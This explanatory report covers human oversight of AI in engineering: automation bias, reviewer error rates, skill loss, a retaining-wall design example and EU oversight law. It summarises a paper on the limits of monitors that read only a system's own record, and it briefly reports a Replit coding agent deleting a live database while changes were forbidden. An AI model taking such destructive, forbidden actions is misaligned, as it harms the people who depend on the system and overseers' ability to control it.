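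More reliable machines do not solve the problem of human supervision. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, explains in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes* that people who monitor AI struggle to stay focused, especially when the system is working well. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

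### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when an inspector closes a sound bridge because software reports a crack. An error of omission is missing a problem that the machine did not flag, as when an inspector overlooks a real crack because the software reported none.

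In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
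|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors and AI, Sánchez (2026) notes that the readings had no consequences for patients and that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use. The figures also compare accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, so they do not show how well the radiologists would have rated the same images unaided.

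Other studies suggest a smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. If clinicians made mistakes in 10% of cases without the software, wrong advice would raise that to 12.6%. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine people examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in weakened arteries). When the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

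Professionals doing their own work may also be harder to mislead than the participants in many experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field. In five of the nine, paid online workers did tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. An engineer who has to sign off on a design has more reason to check it than those workers had to check their answers.

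Errors of omission are probably the greater worry for engineers, because nothing on the screen prompts them to look. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment with ten breast-screening readers. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers typically found 71% when working without it and 39% when working with it. Similarly, an engineer might stop looking for drainage problems once a checking tool reports no faults, even if nobody entered the groundwater data.

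In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses about as much whether it supposedly came from an AI system or a human expert. People may find it hard to reject any confident advice they can't easily check, whether it comes from a machine or a person. If so, a junior engineer reviewing a senior colleague's work would have the same difficulty.

### Cognitive surrender

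Language models may add to the problem because people can ask them for a complete answer with reasons. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as opposed to handing over a limited task, such as arithmetic to a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions to which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

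In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven questions, about a third of them alone and the rest with a chatbot they could consult if they wished. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was correct and 31.5% on questions where it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, although about half of its answers were wrong.

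These results are less damning than the name suggests. If the chatbot was right half the time, people with access to it averaged about 51% correct, better than people on their own. By the same arithmetic, a chatbot would have helped them if it was right more than about 36% of the time. Some people who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake on their own, because the questions are designed to provoke it.

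The extra confidence is more troubling for engineering, because an engineer who feels sure about the ground has no reason to ask for another borehole. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with AI advice were less willing to say they didn't know, even though the experiment rewarded accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the effect might differ in size with a system that is usually right.

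### When a person and a machine do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each one measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well the two did together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score together − average score in the comparison) / standard deviation of the scores

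People working with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). On average, it would therefore have been better to leave the task entirely to the stronger of the two.

People and AI together did better than either alone when people were the better partner (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study that used the same interface, source of participants and AI accuracy for both. The last column of the table shows a calculation of how often at least one partner would be right if their errors were independent.

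| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

If the person always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's, the pair would match the figure in the last column. The pairs identifying birds came close, but those judging reviews did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. People who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling the AI.

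If so, giving a person the final say will worsen results in more and more technical tasks as machines overtake engineers at them. This is less certain because in over 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the whole decision, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Those three showed a gain (g = 0.22), but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) adds that people need opportunities to learn how to work with an AI system, and that research should test this learning directly.

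Sánchez reports a trial that fits this pattern, in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the physicians could not readily tell when the model was right, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation is untested, but it would also apply to a recommendation to use piles instead of a shallow foundation. An engineer can check the sag of a proposed beam in a minute, but to check that recommendation she would have to think through the ground conditions herself.

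### Sharing the work in breast screening

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that tested a different arrangement in ordinary screening of about 106,000 women. The trial compared the standard arrangement, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with one in which AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas.

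Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. According to Sánchez, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. Gommers and colleagues also counted interval cancers, which are missed at one screening and diagnosed before the next, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The true difference could range from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI, so the trial narrowly met its aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more.

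The trial is consistent with the experiments in which AI misled radiologists, because a system can make people worse at catching its mistakes and still improve the overall result, as long as it makes few of them. Suppose, using partly invented figures, that radiologists find 71 of 100 cancers unaided. An AI system flags 90 of the 100. With its help, the radiologists find 85% of those 90, or 76.5, but only 39% of the ten it misses, or about 4. They find about 80 in all, compared with 71 unaided.

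The trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so it cannot show whether AI alone would have done better. Sánchez notes that it also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. But it is strong evidence that software can decide where people should focus their attention. An engineering firm could have software send routine designs to one reviewer and riskier ones to two. The software might class a design as routine even though the ground contains an undocumented trench, so the firm would also need to send a random sample of the routine designs to a second reviewer.

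### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers can change sound designs for the worse as well as correct faulty ones. Suppose that software produces 1,000 designs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects 12 of the 20, but she also spoils 3% of the 980 sound designs, which is about 29. The number of wrong designs after her review is

20 − 12 + 29 = 37

so she has nearly doubled it. These figures are invented, but the same calculation works for any reviewer. If a share e of the designs is wrong, and the reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones and spoils a share s of the sound ones, her review reduces the number of wrong designs only when

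e × c > (1 − e) × s

If 2% of the software's designs are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of those, her review is worthwhile only if she spoils fewer than 1.2% of the sound designs. If she spoils 3%, the review would not be worthwhile even if she caught every wrong design. With that 3% and a 60% catch rate, it would become worthwhile only if at least 4.8% of the software's designs were wrong.

| Wrong designs before review | Share of these caught | Share of sound designs spoiled | Wrong designs after review |
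|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 3% | 37 |
| 20 | 100% | 3% | 29 |
| 20 | 60% | 1% | 18 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 100 | 60% | 3% | 67 |

Reviewers need to be more careful as software improves. If only two designs in 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who caught 60% of them would still introduce more errors than she caught by spoiling more than about one sound design in 830.

Her review could still be worthwhile because, as with the extra boreholes, preventing one costly failure can justify many smaller costs. Leaving aside the cost of her time, the review saves money if the faults she catches would each have cost more than about 2.5 times as much as a spoiled design.

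The firm could also have the reviewer flag designs without changing them. She would flag 41, and a colleague could then test each one with a separate calculation. If the colleague reached the right conclusion 90% of the time, the firm would correct about 11 of the 12 real faults and wrongly change about three sound designs. That would leave about 12 wrong designs instead of 37, and 4% of all designs would need the detailed check.

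### Oversight that exists on paper

Laws often require human oversight without requiring evidence that it reduces errors. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, for example, requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that such rules can legitimise flawed systems. The rules depend on people catching a system's mistakes, which they often cannot do. An agency can still cite the overseer as a reason to consider a system safe, and so use a system it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. The overseer may then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system fails.

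The reviewer in the example above could satisfy such a rule while nearly doubling the number of wrong designs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns of an "illusion of human control" when overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before they rely on it. This could delay some useful systems, but a firm can gather much of the evidence cheaply by testing its reviewers on old designs with known faults.

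*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for an effective overseer. She needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own actions (which exhaustion can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. A legal duty can give her the power to intervene, but not the other three.

People can also oversee a system by looking for patterns in its decisions over days or weeks, then retraining or redesigning it. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, to distinguish it from real-time oversight of individual decisions. Sánchez gives the example of a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false.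 Doctors had not recognised how poor it was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. An engineer who compares a year of predicted and measured settlements could discover that a tool is always wrong on one kind of clay, which nobody reviewing single designs would see.

### Learning and losing the skill to supervise

The Straits Times reports that Amazon requires junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Such a rule depends on a supply of senior engineers who learned by doing the work themselves.

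Prevatt (2026), in *AI Use in Structural Engineering Practice, and the Preservation of Engineering Judgment*, doubts that structural engineering will continue to produce engineers who can supervise automated decisions. Junior engineers have traditionally learned by working through calculations and details, then seeing what happened when the site differed from the assumptions. Some of this work, such as load calculations, connection checks and code compliance, is also among the easiest to automate. If software or other firms take over these tasks, a junior engineer may never follow one problem from the first sketch to the finished structure. The firm would still produce its drawings and reports, so its work could look adequate for years while its engineers understood less and less.

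Prevatt argues from experience and does not measure any loss. Earlier tools took over routine work too, and Prevatt accepts that software and codes have made structures safer. Not all routine work teaches judgement, either. Copying loads into a spreadsheet for the hundredth time probably teaches less than following one retaining wall from the boreholes to the finished drains. But someone who has never estimated the force on a wall will struggle to notice when a simulation gives half the right value.

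*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students who used generative AI for mathematics spent less time studying and retained less knowledge. According to the paper, calculators and spreadsheets had not had this effect, because students still had to work out how to solve the problem, whereas generative AI let them hand over that part as well.

Sánchez found direct evidence of skill loss among doctors in only one study, which covered four Polish colonoscopy centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The centres introduced AI that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or the season may have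 differed between the two periods, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop, and three months is too short to show whether the drop lasts.

Colonoscopies with AI detect adenomas more often, by about 9 percentage points in one trial and 14 in another. If the loss of 6 points without AI is real, a hospital would still detect adenomas more often overall if it used AI in more than about 40% of its colonoscopies. This is less reassuring for engineers. A hospital might do without AI because the equipment is broken, but engineers would mostly work unaided on the cases that the machine cannot handle, where a lapse in skill does the most harm.

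*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) draws on self-reports from software engineering students. One student used AI for parts of a project they had never attempted before, including the database. The AI changed so much at once that the student could not tell whether it was on the right track, and the software never worked as intended. Such accounts do not measure a loss of skill, but they illustrate how people can hand over the most control in work they are least able to check. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes a similar problem in whole teams, which it calls "cognitive debt", a loss of shared understanding that grows as programmers accept code they have not examined.

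Pilots have dealt with automation for decades. The Straits Times reports that their training covers how automatic systems fail, and that they are encouraged to fly by hand now and then. Bainbridge recommended that plant operators control the process themselves for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she advised teaching general strategies for those. She also expected the most successful automated systems to need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would get the least practice at work. An engineering firm could have junior staff design some projects without AI. It could also give them old projects whose ground conditions are now known, so that they could check their answers.

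### Remedies for weak review

There is only poor evidence that telling reviewers more about the AI helps. One of the researchers behind the mammogram experiment suggested to RSNA, the North American radiological society, that systems should show how probable each output is. But neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Explanations can even increase over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, although they help when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out. General training may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians in which wrong advice from a language model made their reasoning less accurate, even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

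A more promising remedy is to have the reviewer work out an answer before she sees the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which asking people to decide first reduced over-reliance. This does not guarantee fewer errors, because a reviewer can become too attached to her own answer and reject a better one. Repeating the whole design would also waste the time the software saved. But she could estimate a few important quantities beforehand, such as the largest force in a wall, and investigate if the software's value differed by more than, say, 20%. Doing this regularly would also give her some of the practice that automation takes away.

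A firm could also mix designs with known faults in among the real ones it sends for review. If one real design in 50 is wrong, a reviewer may go days without finding a fault. Adding 50 faulty designs to 1,000 real ones would raise the rate to one in 15. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. That warning applies most clearly to live control systems. The firm can tell design reviewers that it adds faulty designs, and can remove those designs before anyone builds from them. It would still have to test whether this makes reviewers more alert to real faults.

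Seeding faults is more certain to be useful as a way to measure how many a reviewer catches. A small test gives only a rough estimate. If she finds 12 of 20 seeded faults, her true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If she finds 120 of 200, it is probably between 53% and 67%. Adding designs that the firm knows to be sound would show how many she makes worse.

Some indirect evidence supports limiting how much each person has to review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer mistakes when each correction took extra effort. Faas and colleagues asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marks for 82 exam answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier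 when they concentrated on borderline marks or on the system's known weaknesses, though the study recorded their opinions rather than how many errors they caught.

More time alone will not cure automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed. When Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per question, their accuracy fell, but people with unlimited time still followed about three-quarters of the wrong answers they received. A firm can find a reasonable workload limit for its own reviewers by planting faults in designs and measuring how many they catch at different workloads. If a reviewer caught 90% of the faults at five designs a day but only 60% at ten, splitting the ten between two equally good reviewers would cut the share of faults missed from 40% to 10%.

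## Which engineering decisions need a human, and at what point

Since reviewers miss faults and sometimes spoil sound designs, a firm gains little by having them approve everything a machine produces. It needs to know which decisions benefit from a person's attention, and when. An engineer can set limits in advance on what a machine does, as she does with a protective relay, approve or reject a particular result, or review many results afterwards and change the system.

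### Five features that matter

Given the arguments about judgement, accuracy and authority, five features of a decision matter: how severe and reversible the harm could be, how new the case is, whether an independent check exists, how much time there is, and whether the choice trades one group's interests against another's.

Severe harm justifies more checking, but it does not by itself justify leaving the decision to a person, because the machine may make fewer mistakes. Reversibility helps to show when to check. If money is the only concern, a review is worth having when

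e × c × H > (1 − e) × s × K + R

where e, c and s are, as before, the shares of designs that are wrong, of wrong designs corrected and of sound designs spoiled. H is the cost of a fault that she could have corrected, K the cost of a spoiled design, and R the cost of the review.

Suppose 1% of designs are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of those but spoils 1% of the sound ones. Her review costs £1,500, a spoiled design wastes £20,000 of concrete, and a fault that reaches the site costs £1 million. On average, the review saves £6,000 per design and costs about £1,700, including the spoiled designs, so it is worthwhile. At the sketch stage, where a later check would find the same fault and redrawing would cost £10,000, the review saves only £60 on average. Deaths can't be included in this calculation, but the timing is similar because a wall can't fall on anyone before it is built.

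A tool's test record may not apply to a site unlike those it was tested on, and the tool may not detect the difference. An engineer should therefore compare the site with the tested ones before the design starts, and again if excavation uncovers something unexpected.

A quick independent check can replace a person's review of a result. If a simulation calculates a beam's sag and a separate formula gives a matching result, an engineer gains little by reading through the simulation. Her time is better spent checking the inputs, because both calculations may use the same wrong load.

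When harm would occur before anyone could respond, asking for approval only adds delay. Engineers can instead decide in advance what the machine should do, provided it has an action that is safe in nearly all circumstances. When a decision can wait for weeks, a person can visit the site, ask questions and order tests.

When interests compete, a person with the authority to settle the matter must do so, however skilled the machine is. A thinner wall, for example, might save the client £50,000 but let the neighbour's garden sink by another 20 millimetres. Better software can predict the movement more accurately, but it cannot give the client a right to impose that movement on the neighbour. With the other features, the need for a person depends on what systems can do and how well engineers have tested them, so it will change as the technology improves.

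### A retaining wall from brief to monitoring

The table applies the five features to each stage of a project to build a 5-metre-high retaining wall that will hold up a neighbour's garden above a public footpath. This division of the work is based on reasoning and is not required by any design code.

| Stage | What software may do | What a person must do | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Summarise the site's history, suggest options and estimate their effects | Agree the aim with the client, the neighbour and the authorities, including whether to build a wall at all | Their interests compete, and every later stage depends on the aim |
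| Ground investigation | Search old maps and records, propose borehole positions, classify samples | Walk the site, decide whether the boreholes are enough and order more if something looks odd | The ground may be unusual, and no calculation reveals what nobody measured |
| Load assumptions | Look up standard loads and try high and low values | Choose the groundwater level and loads for the design, and record the reasons | Later checks reuse these values, so they would not expose a mistake |
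| Analysis | Carry out all the calculations | Estimate the main force beforehand and investigate any large difference | A quick independent check exists |
| Code check | Check every clause the software covers, after every change | Decide which clauses apply and check the ones the software leaves out | The task recurs, has known answers and is easy to repeat |
| Optimisation | Search thousands of shapes within fixed limits | Set the aim and the limits, including how far the neighbour's ground may move | The client gains from a cheaper wall while the neighbour bears some of the risk |
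| Approval | Assemble the evidence and list changes and unresolved warnings | Decide whether to release the design for construction, having followed it from the start | Mistakes become expensive to reverse, and somebody must answer for the design |
| Site changes | Compare photographs and measurements with the drawings and pause work when they differ | Decide whether the design still suits the ground | The conditions are new, and construction soon hides them |
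| Monitoring | Read instruments, raise alarms and close the footpath if movement passes a limit | Set the limits in advance, inspect the wall after an alarm and decide when to reopen the path | A collapse may leave no time, while closing a footpath is safe and easy to reverse |

Choosing the groundwater level takes little time but can matter more than the whole analysis. In the textbook theory of earth pressure, dry sand with a friction angle of 30 degrees pushes sideways with a third of its vertical pressure. If the sand weighs 18 kilonewtons per cubic metre, the force on each metre of the wall's length is

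½ × ⅓ × 18 × 5² = 75 kilonewtons

Now suppose the drain behind the wall blocks and water rises to the top. The saturated sand weighs about 20 kilonewtons per cubic metre, but the water supports 9.8 of that, so the sand itself pushes less. The water adds its own pressure, and the total becomes

½ × ⅓ × (20 − 9.8) × 5² + ½ × 9.8 × 5² = 165 kilonewtons

The force is 2.2 times as large, far more than a safety factor of 1.5 would cover. If the engineer had entered dry ground, the wall could pass an error-free analysis and code check and still be much too weak.

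Software can calculate both cases quickly, and it should do so by default. The choice between them depends on whether the drain will still work in 40 years, and so on who will own the wall and whether they will clean the drain. The engineer can either ask the client to commit to maintenance or design for the higher water level. A cursory look at finished plans, like Engineer A's in NSPE's Case 24-2, comes too late for that conversation.

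Optimisation also needs care, because a search accounts only for the goal and limits it is given. Software set to minimise concrete will tend towards a thin wall, which bends more and lets the garden behind it settle. Engineers can add a limit on movement, but the client and the neighbour first have to agree on what it should be.

For garden walls 1 metre high on well-surveyed ground, an engineer could do most of the nine human tasks just once, by approving a standard range of designs, and let software issue designs within that range. Someone would still have to confirm that each site falls within the range. The footpath wall is too high and too close to passers-by for this approach.

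### What a system's own record cannot settle

A general argument supports spending so much human effort on the ground and the loads. In October 2026 Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, used the term "anchor" for a point where outside information, or a standard that people have authorised, enters an automated system. They wanted to know when a monitor can certify that a system is still pursuing the goal people gave it. Their main argument has four steps:

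1. A monitor reads only the system's own record, meaning its inputs, intermediate states, outputs and logs.
2. Two possible cases leave exactly the same record, but the system has kept to its goal in only one of them.
3. Given the same record, the monitor must reach the same verdict on both cases.
4. So its verdict on one of them is wrong, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help.

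In one of their examples, a software agent has to update service A and reaches it through an alias, a name that stands for an address. A hidden setting may direct the alias to service B instead, without changing any message the agent receives. Only outside information, such as an authenticated identity for the service, can distinguish the two cases. False references raise the same problem. Li and colleagues cite a report by the consultancy Deloitte, published by the Australian government, that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Nobody could have told from the report alone that the quotation was false, because a genuine one could have looked the same.

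The argument also applies to the wall if two different sites can produce the same record. Suppose three boreholes on each site find dry sand. One site is dry throughout, but the other has a pocket of perched water between the boreholes. Software that reads only the borehole logs will recommend the same wall for both. A fourth borehole would distinguish the sites only if it hit the water.

This result means that outside information is needed, but it does not have to come from a person. A piezometer, which measures water pressure in the ground, could supply it automatically. A person with only the borehole logs would do no better than software, because the proof applies to any monitor that reads the record. The engineer in Rustell's story did better because she also had photographs and remembered a similar site.

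Li and colleagues accept that sensors and procedures can supply outside information. Their case for human judgement rests on a separate premise. They consider only systems that serve human purposes, and they define the goal as a standard set by a person or institution with the authority to do so. On that definition, a machine cannot gain the authority to change the goal just by becoming more capable. The premise is reasonable for deciding how far a neighbour's garden may sink, but it is an assumption that the proof about records does not establish.

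The proof also rules out only a monitor that is never wrong. Suppose 5 in 100 sites with logs like these have perched water. Software that always assumes dry ground will be right 95% of the time, but that is not good enough here. If extra boreholes would reliably find the water, they would have a 5% chance of preventing a failure, well above the 2% that justified their cost in the earlier example.

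Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can determine, for every possible system, whether it will keep its goal forever. They imagine a system that runs an arbitrary program and switches to another goal if the program stops. Predicting the switch would mean solving the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Turing showed that no computer can solve this problem in every case. The proof has little bearing on a wall's monitoring system, because engineers can keep the system simple and check its behaviour over a fixed period. They acknowledge that their result does not apply to such restricted cases.

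### How many steps between checks

AI agents can now carry out long chains of work, such as choosing a type of wall, entering the loads, running the analysis and revising the dimensions. Li and colleagues offer a formula for how many steps an agent should take before an outside check. If each step has a probability of at least p of being right, given that the earlier steps were right, then a run of L steps is entirely right with a probability of at least p^L. A firm chooses a target τ for that probability and requires

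p^L ≥ τ

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln p, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives L ≤ ln τ / ln p. The largest whole number of steps is therefore

L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, the calculation is −0.693 / −0.0513 = 13.5, so the agent may take 13 steps. With p = 0.99 and τ = 0.9, it is −0.1054 / −0.01005 = 10.5, which allows 10.

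| Chance that each step is right (p) | Target for the whole run (τ) | Steps between checks (L*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 10 |

An agent that makes a fifth as many mistakes may therefore need checking more often if the firm also sets a stricter target. A target of 0.5 allows an even chance of at least one error before each check, which is far too lenient for a structural design unless the check is very good. For any given target, better agents need fewer checks, and the permitted spacing between checks grows without limit as p approaches 1.

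The formula assumes that each run starts from a correct state and that p holds for every situation the agent may meet. The steps do not have to be independent. The firm has to measure p for its own work. As with the earlier test runs, 95% confidence takes n = ln 0.05 / ln p correct steps in a row. Dividing this by the formula for spacing gives

n / L = ln 0.05 / ln τ

which is about 28 when τ is 0.9. To let an agent run for 10 steps between checks, the firm would need about 284 correct test steps in a row, and for 100 steps it would need about 2,840.

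The quality of a check matters as well as its timing. For a 100-step task with p = 0.95, Li and colleagues place eight checks no more than 13 steps apart and suppose that each corrects 99% of the errors that reach it. The chance that any of the eight leaves an error behind is then at most 3.8%. With a single check at the end, the limit is 1.0%. The lower figure does not show that one check is better, because the 3.8% includes errors that a later check might repair, while the 1.0% depends on a reviewer still correcting 99% of errors after 100 unchecked steps. By then, the contractor may also have acted on the errors.

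Li and colleagues also assume that a check never spoils correct work, but reviewers sometimes spoil it. The reviewer from the earlier example corrects 60% of faulty work and spoils 3% of sound work. If an agent takes 10 steps with p = 0.99, her check raises the chance of a correct result from 90.4% to 93.5%. If p is 0.999, it lowers the chance from 99.0% to 96.6%. A firm should therefore measure both rates for its reviewers before it uses the formula to decide how often they should step in.

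For physical work, spacing checks evenly matters less than checking before each step that is hard to undo. Li and colleagues mention a coding agent made by the software company Replit, which deleted a company's live database while no changes were allowed. On the wall project, a person or a tool must confirm that the drain is there before the contractor fills in behind the wall and covers it with soil. Software that compares a photograph with the drawings might be enough, if tests had shown that it detects missing drains.

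Li and colleagues also group tasks by the oversight they need, based on how easily someone can verify the output, how long and irreversible the work is, how contested the goal is, and how much accountability the task carries. They say the release of a safety-critical engineering design needs a final human signature where the rules require a person to be accountable. Those rules vary from place to place, and the most detailed ones for AI have not yet taken effect.

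### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

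The article does not require a person to approve each decision. A water company could let a controller act within limits if operators could monitor it and stop it safely. Only remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, needs separate confirmation by two people, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts. Systems on the market by those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

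The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. A learned controller that prevents dangerous pressure in a gas network could therefore count as high-risk. Software that only designs a retaining wall probably would not count under this heading, because it does not run any of these services. That does not mean a mistake in the design would be less dangerous.

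The European Union also clarified that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component, but AI that only improves efficiency or convenience does not. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the first rule can include systems that seem unrelated to safety. A program that schedules pumps to save electricity might qualify if a bad schedule could flood a street.

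The Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which Article 14 will apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The change affects machines such as an excavator with a learned system that stops it when someone walks behind it. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

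Under the Machinery Regulation's section on ergonomics, reproduced by Certifico, designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration and avoid letting a machine set the pace of work. A manufacturer that relied on an operator to watch a reliable machine all day, in case it made a mistake, would find the first requirement hard to satisfy. Bainbridge's writing on monitoring supports that requirement.

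In the United States, a licensed engineer's duty comes mainly from responsible charge. The 21 people interviewed for the ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) included licensing officials. The institute is the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, a trade association. Like NSPE, the officials held that reviewing finished documents is not enough, and they added that the engineer must know enough to evaluate the AI's analysis independently. These are views from interviews, and an engineer must follow her own state board's rules where they differ. But the officials' view fits the division of work on the retaining wall, where the engineer chooses the water level long before there is anything to sign.

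### How firms review AI-assisted work now

For *Human Expertise and AI in Civil Engineering*, Volpe, Simmons and Beddoes collected interviews, surveys and journals from 17 American civil engineers with up to ten years' experience. Some of their employers had private AI models and encouraged staff to use them, while others had blocked every public AI service on company computers. Several engineers worried about confidential client data. All 17 saw AI as a tool, not a replacement, and one stressed that the engineer who signs remains responsible.

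Firms can use AI more without giving it more authority. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a discussion between academics and people from industry, reports the industry contributor's observation that many current uses still involve generating text, images and code. An error in a draft email is easier to correct than one in a pump controller, so a high rate of use is weak evidence of what firms have delegated.

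Practice is also uneven in engineering that relies heavily on software. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. At a company that makes crew-planning software for airlines, AI generates 22% of the code in use. In one government ministry, 94% of staff use generative AI every day, although officials are still writing the policies for it. An architect of driver-assistance systems works to a target of one failure in 100 million hours. A consultant on underwater vehicles described a customer who wanted to start a fully autonomous mission by pressing one button. Meeting that request meant dividing the project into 250 parts that engineers could test.

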